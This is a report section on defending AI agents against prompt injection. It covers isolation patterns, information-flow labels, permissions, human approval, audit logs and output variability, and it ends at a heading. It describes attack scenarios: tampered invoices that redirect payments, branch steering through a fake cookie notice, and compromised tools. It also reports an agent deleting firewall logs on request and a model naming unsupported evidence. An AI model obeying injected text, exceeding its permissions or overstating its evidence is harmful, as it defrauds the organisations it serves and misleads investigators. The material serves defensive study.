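CaMeL is an elaborate example of a broader class of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, some much simpler than CaMeL, and apply them to ten applications, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineering agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
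|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through outside text; a dishonest user can still choose any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no powers reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines | Falsify the answer about their own document |
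| Dual model | A planner handles untrusted content only by name, while a reader without tools processes it | Falsify the values that the reader extracts |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless policies check them |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

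In their example of map-reduce, an assistant has to find the month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In a naive design, hostile instructions in one file could make the assistant send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The hostile instructions can then at most get their own file misclassified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one.

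Each pattern gains security by giving up flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and advise organisations to build agents for particular jobs. This suits a payments department, where most of the work follows a few known procedures, better than an intelligence cell that cannot predict what it will be asked.

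### Information-flow control in FIDES

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. CaMeL's tags are one version. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built another, FIDES, at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the system derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label combines the old ones:

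$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

Data drawn from two sources is labelled untrusted if either source was, and only readers on both sources' lists may read it. Suppose the invoice is untrusted and open to the payments team and the supplier, while the cleaning contract is trusted and open to the payments team and the lawyers. A note based on both is untrusted, and only the payments team may read it.

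Software checks these labels against two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. Data may leave only if everyone who will receive it is on its list of readers.

The planner in FIDES, unlike CaMeL's, chooses one step at a time and can adjust to what it finds. If a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the policies block any later payment. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether the invoice quotes a purchase order. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it, though the answer may be false.

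Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Part of AgentDojo | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
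|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Team messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost work except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the FIDES travel figure rose to 68%. Banking is harder to improve with a better model because in about 44% of the tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policies then block the payment, as their designers intended.

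The zero in the attack test also depends on the policies used, which checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but did not check the tool's arguments. An agent that passed on the fraudster's account number without opening the variable would have satisfied them. A company using FIDES for invoices would need a policy that also requires the recipient to be trusted.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the one in the table exaggerate the drawbacks of such controls. In practice, agents without labels often ask a person to confirm every consequential action, whereas the tests let them act without confirmation. They therefore counted how many confirmations each design would need. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's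 o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 confirmations across AgentDojo's successful tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia needs fewer confirmations because it lets a user declare a whole document trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But a clerk who glanced at the tampered invoice and declared it trusted would also approve the false account number.

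### The Rule of Two and the privilege-drop rule

Labels and interpreters take considerable engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a designer can apply on paper. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

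An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads a supplier's file, has access to the company's accounts and sends money. The company could remove the third property by letting the assistant only prepare payments and having a person release them. It could also restrict the assistant to files from known senders, but the tampered invoice came from a known sender's mailbox.

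Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft and extends the last one to cover any change the agent can make, including payments. Like those conditions, it does not cover attacks such as the bunq demonstration, which cause harm through the answer the user reads. Meta acknowledges this gap and counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes". For a bank, the consequences would probably be more serious if an attack made its own app ask customers to log in again.

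David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The wording comes from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a supplier may submit an invoice and ask when the company will pay, but may not make the payment. A model that has read the invoice should have no more power than the supplier, so only a component that has not read it may send the money.

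The middle column of the FIDES table gives an idea of how much this rule reduces performance when a single model does all the work. That agent lost access to tools with serious consequences as soon as untrusted text entered its context, and its banking score fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. The rule is more practical when the designer splits the work between models, as CaMeL does, so that only the model reading untrusted text loses its privileges.

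Taken literally, the rule would prevent the staff officer's assistant from summarising secret reports together with a web page written by a member of the public. The page's author has no right to see the reports, so a model that had read the page would not be allowed to read them. A system with labels could allow the combination and mark the summary as both secret and untrusted.

### Comparison with military classification

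Armed forces labelled information long before language models existed. US Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could cause. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned such levels into rules for computers. Under these rules, a user may not read above their clearance, and a program that has read secret data may not write it to a less secret place. The confidentiality labels in FIDES follow the same logic. A document that draws on Secret and Confidential material becomes Secret, and if one source is releasable to three allies and another to only two of them, the result may go only to those two.

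Classification markings show who may read a text, not who could have written it, so they are not equivalent to integrity labels. An intercepted enemy message may be Secret even though an adversary wrote every word of it, and a public manual from the defence ministry may be entirely trustworthy. A military system that treated its classified holdings as safe for a model to obey would therefore be vulnerable to any hostile text that its own collectors had gathered.

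Later in the same decade, Kenneth Biba proposed integrity rules that in effect reversed Bell and LaPadula's, so that less trusted data could not flow into more trusted places. Armed forces never adopted integrity markings for documents as widely as classification. NATO intelligence staff grade reports for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the content, but these grades help a reader decide whether to believe a report. A highly rated source can still forward a file that contains someone else's hostile text. To use labels like those in FIDES, an armed force would also have to record who could have written each passage, and keep that record when staff copy text from one report to another.

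Lowering a label also takes judgement in both settings. An authorised official must decide to declassify a document. Similarly, Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia's users declare private data public, because whether disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to have a person approve each transfer.

FIDES gives a weaker guarantee of secrecy than a classified system might need. It is designed to stop secret data from flowing directly to places where an outsider can read it. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that influenced those calls. The guarantee also doesn't cover clues such as timing. Preventing these leaks would require forbidding almost any outward action after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

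### False content, policy writing and open-ended work

All these designs control actions but leave the content of an answer largely unprotected. In an example from Costa et al., a user asks an assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES guarantees that the message goes to the right person, but one of the emails can still cause the isolated model to write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

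False content can also affect actions when a plan contains a choice. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice at once if it is overdue and otherwise to wait, the fraudster only has to change the due date to trigger the payment, which was already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agent's plan included dealing with cookie notices, so they disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent's click led to a site the attacker controlled.

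Someone also has to write the policies, assign the labels and keep both up to date. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI, but this work made him nervous because he still finds existing access rules hard after two decades in software security. Benchmarks make the work look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a bank has no such list of attacks and must label every field itself. Separating the planner from the reader also does not protect against direct injection, because the planner trusts the user's request, so the policies must limit what any customer can ask for.

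Open-ended tasks suit these designs least, because the planner has to anticipate surroundings it cannot see. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo contained about five tool calls and four branches on average. Their own plans for operating a computer needed about 41 calls and 40 branches, many of them precautions that a given run never used. Even so, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Wang and colleagues similarly found that some defences of this kind refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

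A summarising assistant can still use part of the map-reduce design. An isolated model could summarise each of the night's reports separately, while ordinary software lists every report received and places each summary beside its source. Hostile text in one report could then falsify that report's summary but could not remove or change another's. The officer would lose the speed of reading a single connected account and would have to connect the reports without the model's help.

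## Permissions, agent identity and human approval

CaMeL and FIDES both rely on ordinary software to refuse some of an agent's actions. That software must identify the agent making a request and check what the agent may do and when a person must approve first. Organisations have long used logins, access rights and countersignatures to control what employees and conventional programs do, and official advice on agents mostly adapts these controls. They work less well for agents in one respect, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still acts under its own valid login.

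### The six-agency guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the document their first cyber security guidance specifically on agents.

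The agencies sort the risks into five kinds:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent does harm through a misunderstanding, a loophole or an attack. In one example, an insider without special rights asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.
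- **Structure:** agents and tools depend on one another, so an error or a compromise in one can spread to the rest.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which component or decision caused an action.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out a bank's transaction assistant, which reads customers' accounts, and the staff officer's summariser, which reads military reports. Yet the agencies also acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they spend many pages on how to secure actions that are neither low-risk nor reversible. The advice has no legal force, and many banks will probably treat it as a starting point. The agencies recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access in stages.

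They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A company may be able to drop the task or automate it another way with less risk. For instance, matching invoices against purchase orders rarely requires a language model once the figures are in a database.

### The procurement scenario

To illustrate privilege risks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an organisation that uses an agent to manage purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust whatever it does.

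An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had considered the tool dangerous, but it gives the attacker the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker sends carefully written requests that make the agent do things an ordinary user could not, and uses these privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off. The audit logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

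The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies do not explain exactly how the attacker gets from the tool to the payments. The tool's software might use the agent's credentials directly. Or the tool might return hostile text that leads the agent to make the payments itself, which would be an indirect prompt injection. Several of the recommended controls block the use of stolen credentials but have little effect on injected text, so a bank needs to plan for both.

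### Where each control would break the attack

**Least privilege** means giving a user or an agent only the access needed for its current task. The purchasing agent had to read contracts, write to suppliers and perhaps prepare payments. It did not need the right to change contracts or approve payments. If the agent had lacked those rights, an attacker could not have used stolen credentials or injected text to get a payment approved, but could still have read contracts and sent suppliers misleading emails.

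It is hard to decide in advance what permissions an agent needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when designers cannot fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask who may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any one of them. SC Media's *Black Hat* reported from a security conference in August that some practitioners now speak of "least agency" instead. The term usually means restricting how much an agent may decide for itself as well as what it can access. A purchasing agent that can only choose among approved suppliers has less agency than one that can add new ones, even if both can read the same files.

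**An approved list of tools** would have applied earlier. The agencies recommend that agents use only listed versions of listed tools, and that the organisation check these regularly. If the attacker had altered the tool's code, it would no longer have matched the list, and the system could have refused to load it. The list would not have helped if the attacker had compromised a service that the tool contacts, because the organisation's copy of the tool would have been unchanged.

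**Isolation** limits what a compromised tool can reach. An organisation can run each tool in a restricted environment that has no access to the agent's keys or the financial system. This would have blocked the theft of credentials, but the agent must still read what the tool returns, so hostile text could still reach it. Isolation can also stop an attacker from moving between agents. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them.

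**A separate cryptographic identity** gives each agent its own secret key to prove its identity. The payment system checks the proof against a register of known agents and refuses any agent not on it. The compromised tool would then have had to make requests under its own name, and a minor tool should not have permission to approve payments. Other agents could also have verified that a message came from the purchasing agent, though not that its content was sound. Identity alone does not protect against injected text, because the real agent makes the request with a genuine proof.

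**Authorisation at every call** addresses the one-off review in the scenario. A central policy service checks each request and decides whether the agent may take that action at that time. A policy that considers only the agent's identity would let an injected payment through, but one that also considers the transaction can refuse a payment with no matching purchase order, whatever made the agent request it. Every action then depends on the central service, so a bank has to decide in advance that payments stop if the service fails.

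**Short-lived credentials**, such as tokens that expire when a job ends, give a thief much less time to use them. Many agents instead hold a key or token that works for months, and anyone who copies it can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Even with short-lived tokens, an attacker who still controls the tool could steal each new one as it arrives. A system can therefore tie each token to a secret key that never leaves the agent, so that a copied token is useless without that key.

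**Limits on outbound connections** would have stopped the tool from sending contracts to the attacker's server or fetching new instructions from it. The agencies list outbound network traffic among the actions that may need human approval. For routine traffic, a fixed list of permitted addresses is more practical than having a person approve every connection. This control mainly protects data, because a fraudulent payment would leave through the bank's normal payment channel. Data can still leak through permitted addresses, and EchoLeak got past such a list by using a permitted Microsoft service.

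The agencies give no figures for how much any of these controls reduces the risk. The reasoning behind the controls is sound, and most have a long record in conventional security. But that record comes mostly from systems in which a program was usually carrying out the wishes of the logged-in user.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Many agents have no identity of their own. According to NIST, people often give an agent their personal or company login because it is the quickest way to get it working. If a bank employee does this, the bank's systems record the employee as having made every payment the agent makes. Because the records don't distinguish between the two, the employee can plausibly deny their own payments and may struggle to prove that the agent made the others. NIST considers this especially serious in financial transactions, where the parties need to prove who authorised what.

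NIST holds that existing standards already cover much of the problem inside a company. OAuth, which many websites use, lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it their password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows much narrower grants, so a clerk could authorise an agent to pay a specific amount to a specific account instead of giving it general access to payments. If hostile text later caused the agent to attempt a payment to someone else, the grant would not cover that payment.

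Customers' own agents are harder to identify, because a bank does not control how they identify themselves. If a customer has shared a login with an agent, the bank may not be able to tell the two apart. Two industry coalitions told NIST that current bot detection doesn't solve this, because it is designed to block automation rather than confirm that a customer has delegated a task. They want a verifiable link between each agent and the person who authorised it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

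NIST's own project is still at an early stage. NIST published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on systems that it builds and tests in its laboratory with commercial products. In mid-November the project was still collecting comments and had not yet produced a draft project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of AI).

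Booth and colleagues also limit the project's initial work to agents inside an organisation, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources. That would exclude customers' payment agents and a counterparty's trading agent, which a bank might want covered. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said US government agencies still lack a shared system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

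Identifying an agent can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan (2026) raises this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an internet standards meeting where agent identity was a recurring theme. If an intelligence analyst's agent identified itself to every website as working for a defence ministry, it would reveal to an adversary what the ministry was reading and let the adversary show it a tailored version of the page. An armed force would therefore want strong identification inside its own systems and much less outside them.

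### Which actions need approval, and what the approver must see

Most guidance adds human approval for actions that permissions alone cannot make safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend it wherever a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, with system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, hostile text could lead the agent to classify a payment as routine and skip approval.

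The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person joins them when the stakes are high. Extra agents are a weak safeguard against injection if they run on the same model and read the same text, since an injection that misleads one may mislead the others. They are more useful if each sees different evidence, for example when only one reads the invoice and another reads the purchase order.

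The value of an approval depends on the information the approver sees. In the earlier example, a fraudster had altered an invoice from Harland Cleaning. A clerk who saw only "Pay Harland Cleaning €9,400?" would probably agree, because Harland is a regular supplier and nothing in the agent's wording suggests a problem. If the agent has read hostile text, its explanation of the payment may be part of the attack. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the action itself and from trusted records. The table applies this to four actions from the agencies' guidance or the procurement scenario.

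| Action | What the approver should see |
|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier | The account number and amount the payment system will use, beside those in the supplier register and purchase order |
| Change to a contract | The old and new wording side by side, and the name of the person who asked for the change |
| Sending a file outside | The file itself, its sensitivity label and the full address of every recipient |
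| Deleting records | A list of the records, and whether a backup exists |

The approval must also apply only to the exact details the approver saw. Otherwise, an agent could change the account number after the clerk approves the payment. To prevent this, the clerk's device can sign the payment details with a secret key, and the payment system can refuse any payment whose details do not match the signature. ISACA's *RSA 2026*, a conference report from the professional body for IT auditors, describes an emerging practice in which agents must stop and obtain a person's cryptographic signature before making a financial transfer, releasing software or accessing sensitive data.

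### The rule that two people make a payment

Banks have long required one person to enter a large payment and another to release it, known as dual control or maker-checker. A thief therefore has to corrupt or deceive both people. When an agent prepares a payment and a person releases it, the agent takes the place of the first employee. The purchasing agent in the scenario could approve payments by itself, so the organisation had in effect given up dual control.

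If a clerk asks an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, one person controls both steps. The approval protects the company against prompt injection, but not against a dishonest clerk. A company that wants both protections needs a second employee to release the payment.

Dual control also fails when both people rely on the same false document. Fraudsters have exploited this for years with forged invoices, and an agent that copies the account number from the invoice to the approval screen would create the same weakness. The second person needs evidence the fraudster could not have supplied, such as the supplier register or a call to a telephone number already on file.

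Agents can also create more payments to approve. An employee might enter a few dozen in a day, and a colleague can check them at a similar pace, but an agent can prepare hundreds in minutes. Approving 300 payments would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, which would leave the approver little time to look anything up.

### Approval by habit

People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on logins in which a criminal with a stolen password keeps sending approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that often asks for permission can create the same habit without any attacker. When a hostile payment request arrives, the employee may approve it to keep the work moving. The company then has a record that the employee consented, but no evidence that anyone considered the payment.

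NIST argues by analogy and includes no test of people supervising agents. Older research on related tasks partly supports its argument. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, compared with 33% for Firefox users. For warnings about malware and phishing, the rates ranged from 7% to 23%. People did not ignore every warning, and the gap between the browsers suggests that the design and frequency of warnings affect how many people ignore.

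Approvers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. A bank therefore cannot assume that experienced staff, or a second approver looking at the same screen, will solve the problem.

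### Whether review counts as a security control

Critics conclude that an organisation should not depend on a person to catch an attack. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that a security strategy in aerospace and defence has already failed if it depends on an engineer noticing a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line agent log. It recommends that people audit the rules governing the agents and let those rules control individual transactions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies may soon run thousands of agents, which strengthens this argument.

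The argument is convincing for routine work. A person who reviews every step of every task will miss things, while a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts applies every time. But rules can only enforce what their writers anticipated. A company may have a good reason to pay a new supplier urgently, and ordinary software cannot judge whether the reason is genuine. A person has to decide, and a clerk who would rush through 300 approvals could spend ten minutes on each if there were only five.

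Human approval therefore works best for rare and consequential actions, after permissions and automatic rules have dealt with the rest. Prudentia moved in this direction by asking users for fewer confirmations. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's intended actions once, before it starts. This reduces interruptions, but a payment would still need its own check, because the agent may find a false account number after the person has approved the plan.

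A bank can test whether its approvers are paying attention by adding harmless false requests to their queue and counting how many they reject. This would give the bank a failure rate for human approval, as attack tests do for a model. Armed forces could do the same with requests to release documents. The test works only if the false requests resemble a careful attack. Obvious ones would be easier to catch and make the failure rate look too low, as old attacks do when used to test a filter.

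Human approval adds little protection when an assistant writes summaries, because an officer asked to confirm that a summary looks correct cannot see what it omits.

### Spending limits, delays and reversal

Some attacks will pass every check, so the remaining controls are meant to limit the damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

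A spending limit for each payment is a weak control by itself, because an attacker can make many payments below it. A limit of €10,000 would allow 50 fraudulent payments to take up to €500,000. A daily limit on the agent's total spending puts a ceiling on the loss:

$$\text{maximum loss} = \text{daily limit} \times \text{days of spending before someone stops the agent}$$

If an agent has a daily payment limit of €20,000 and a fraud goes unnoticed for three days, the company loses at most €60,000. Halving the detection time lowers this maximum as much as halving the limit, without holding up honest payments. The payment system itself has to enforce the limit. If the company runs several agents, they also need a shared limit, or an attacker could use each one's allowance in turn.

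The formula assumes that someone can stop the agent quickly. In a poll reported by ISACA, however, 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. These times are the respondents' own estimates, and a timed drill would be better evidence.

A delay gives the company time to discover a fraud while it can still cancel the payment. Holding only first payments to new or changed accounts would affect few honest suppliers and would have delayed the payment to the false account on the Harland invoice. But the delay is useful only if the payment is checked during it, for example by comparing it with the purchase order or sending an automatic message to the supplier's existing contact address. If the fraudster controls that mailbox, as in the Harland example, the company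 has to telephone the supplier instead.

Some of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. An organisation can restore an altered contract from an earlier version, provided the agent cannot delete the versions. It can remove a poisoned note from an assistant's memory if it knows which note to remove. A bank may recover a transfer if the receiving bank freezes the money in time, but the chances fall quickly once the recipient moves it on. Nobody can recall a classified report or a customer's account details after an outsider has read them, so the check on a disclosure has to come before the agent sends anything.

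## Audit records and reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose the clerk approved the tampered invoice from Harland Cleaning, the agent sent €9,400 to the fraudster's account, and a week later the real supplier called to ask for its money. The company now has to explain the payment to its bank, and perhaps to the police. An access log will not be enough, because the investigator needs answers to these questions:

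- Which text led to the payment, and who wrote it?
- Which versions of the model, the system prompt and the tools were running?
- Which automatic checks ran, and what was the result of each?
- Who approved the payment, and what did they see when they did?

### A record for a disputed payment

The software around the model has to save the answers as events happen, because nobody can recover most of them later. The table shows what the software could have saved for the Harland payment.

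| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Clerk 114, 09:14: pay this morning's invoice from Harland Cleaning |
| Versions | Exact model identifier and settings; system prompt 12; payment tool 3.1 |
| Context window | in-1, system prompt; in-2, clerk's request; in-3, invoice; with a full copy of each |
| Origin of outside text | in-3: attachment to an email from Harland's usual address, received 08:51 |
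| Tool call | 09:15: pay €9,400 to the account ending 4471 |
| Source of each value | Account number and amount both appear in in-3 and in no other item |
| Automatic checks | Injection filter: passed. €10,000 limit: passed. Purchase-order match: not run |
| Approval | Clerk 114, 09:16; the screen showed the supplier's name and the amount, but no account number |
| Result | Payment system accepted the transfer at 09:16 |

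The investigator can tell from this record that the account number came from the invoice, that the clerk never saw it, and that nobody compared the amount with the purchase order. The record does not identify who wrote the invoice, because the fraudster used Harland's real mailbox. To find that out, the investigator needs login records from Harland's email provider. The agent's record also does not prove that the instruction hidden in the invoice had any effect, since an agent that ignored the instruction would have copied the same account number.

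Many logs do not record where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a simple list of events may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from that page or from the user.

Labels such as "in-3" are useful only if the record also preserves what they refer to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this with 64 cases from simulated AgentDojo banking runs, in which the agent had to cite the inputs behind each action. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then acted as investigators and had to identify the stored record each citation referred to. In 28 cases they could do this only with a table linking labels to records. Without the table, the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, but Sonnet still named a record in 26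 of them.

Of those 26 answers, 22 happened to be correct, but they would still be a poor basis for a dispute because the company could not show the other side why they were right. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, so a company should leave this part of an investigation to ordinary software.

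Some agents do not save the context window, the most important field in an audit record. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by comparing copies of the computer's disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw's transcripts contained messages, tool calls and results, but not the exact text the model received each time it ran. Part of that text comes from the assistant's memory files, which may have changed by the time an investigator reads them.

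### Obstacles named in the six-agency guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give several reasons why an organisation may struggle to explain an agent's action even when it keeps logs. One, as in their procurement scenario, is that a misused agent's log entries look like normal work. The agent's answers can look normal too. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants tried to make agents do something harmful without showing any sign of it in the final answer. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, and at least once against each of the 13 models. A saved copy of what the user saw is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

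Chains of agents make it harder to locate an error. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, separate agents plan, retrieve information and act to approve payments. When a payment goes wrong, the evidence is scattered across their logs. Agents can also start other agents without the operator noticing. Gruber and Hilgert report that when OpenClaw starts another agent, the new agent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from a user. An investigator who found only that transcript might blame a person. The agencies recommend a single log for all messages between agents and a record of every delegation that shows who granted the authority and when it expires.

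Tools may also run on systems that the organisation does not monitor, such as a supplier's server. The agent's log then shows what the agent sent and received, but not what else the tool did with the data. A bank can record traffic at the edge of its own network, but it needs the supplier's logs to reconstruct what happened beyond it. It should secure access to those logs by contract before an incident.

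Logs also become very long and repetitive, partly because an agent sends its growing context window to the model again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, saving the whole window every time stores about 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging but don't specify a method. A system could save each item once and then, for each step, save only an ordered list of the items in the window. It would also have to record any item that the software shortened or dropped.

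### Why the same prompt can produce different actions

The agencies also warn that an agent may act differently when given an apparently identical prompt. Gruber and Hilgert saw this when they repeated a request for a reminder. OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file, and the two actions left different traces on the disk.

Part of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose at random among the likelier next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the likeliest token, but its output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds up numbers. Computers round these sums, so a different order can give a slightly different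 result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how consistently models repeat their outputs on financial tasks such as answering questions about company filings and writing database queries. They ran five models 480 times in total. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so only 12.5% of the time. They concluded that small models suit regulated work better. Five models are too few to establish that, and the way each model was served may explain much of the difference.

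*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a later experiment that directly tested the effect of how a model is served. Researchers sent 70 prompts to Gemma 4 31B running on their own server. Each prompt produced the same output every time when they used software that makes each result independent of the batch. When they switched that software off and several requests arrived at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. A bank or military headquarters that runs its own model can therefore make its output much more repeatable.

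Customers of a hosted model have less control. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent labels within each day, but on one or two prompts the label changed the next day, even though the model's identifier stayed the same. Recording the model's name and version therefore does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce its output later.

Agents vary more in how they reach a decision than in the decision itself. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-quality cases. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of the data-quality cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

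*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the exercise in July with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It ran each of 100 cases three times and also compared what the agents sent to their tools and received back. It measured the share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
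| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Three runs that all differ would still score 33% on this measure, so the figures in the last column are quite low. Some differences are harmless, such as a reworded explanation, but others change the evidence. In one case, all three runs of Sonnet called the same four tools and decided to escalate a data problem to a person. One run used a search term that found no history, while the other two found a note on 50 earlier cases. An auditor who re-ran the agent and compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

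A repeatable answer can also be wrong. In another test in the same study, a small model called Granite gave the same answer three times to a case about a discrepancy in accounts, and that answer broke the task's explicit rule.

### Replaying a run and recording it

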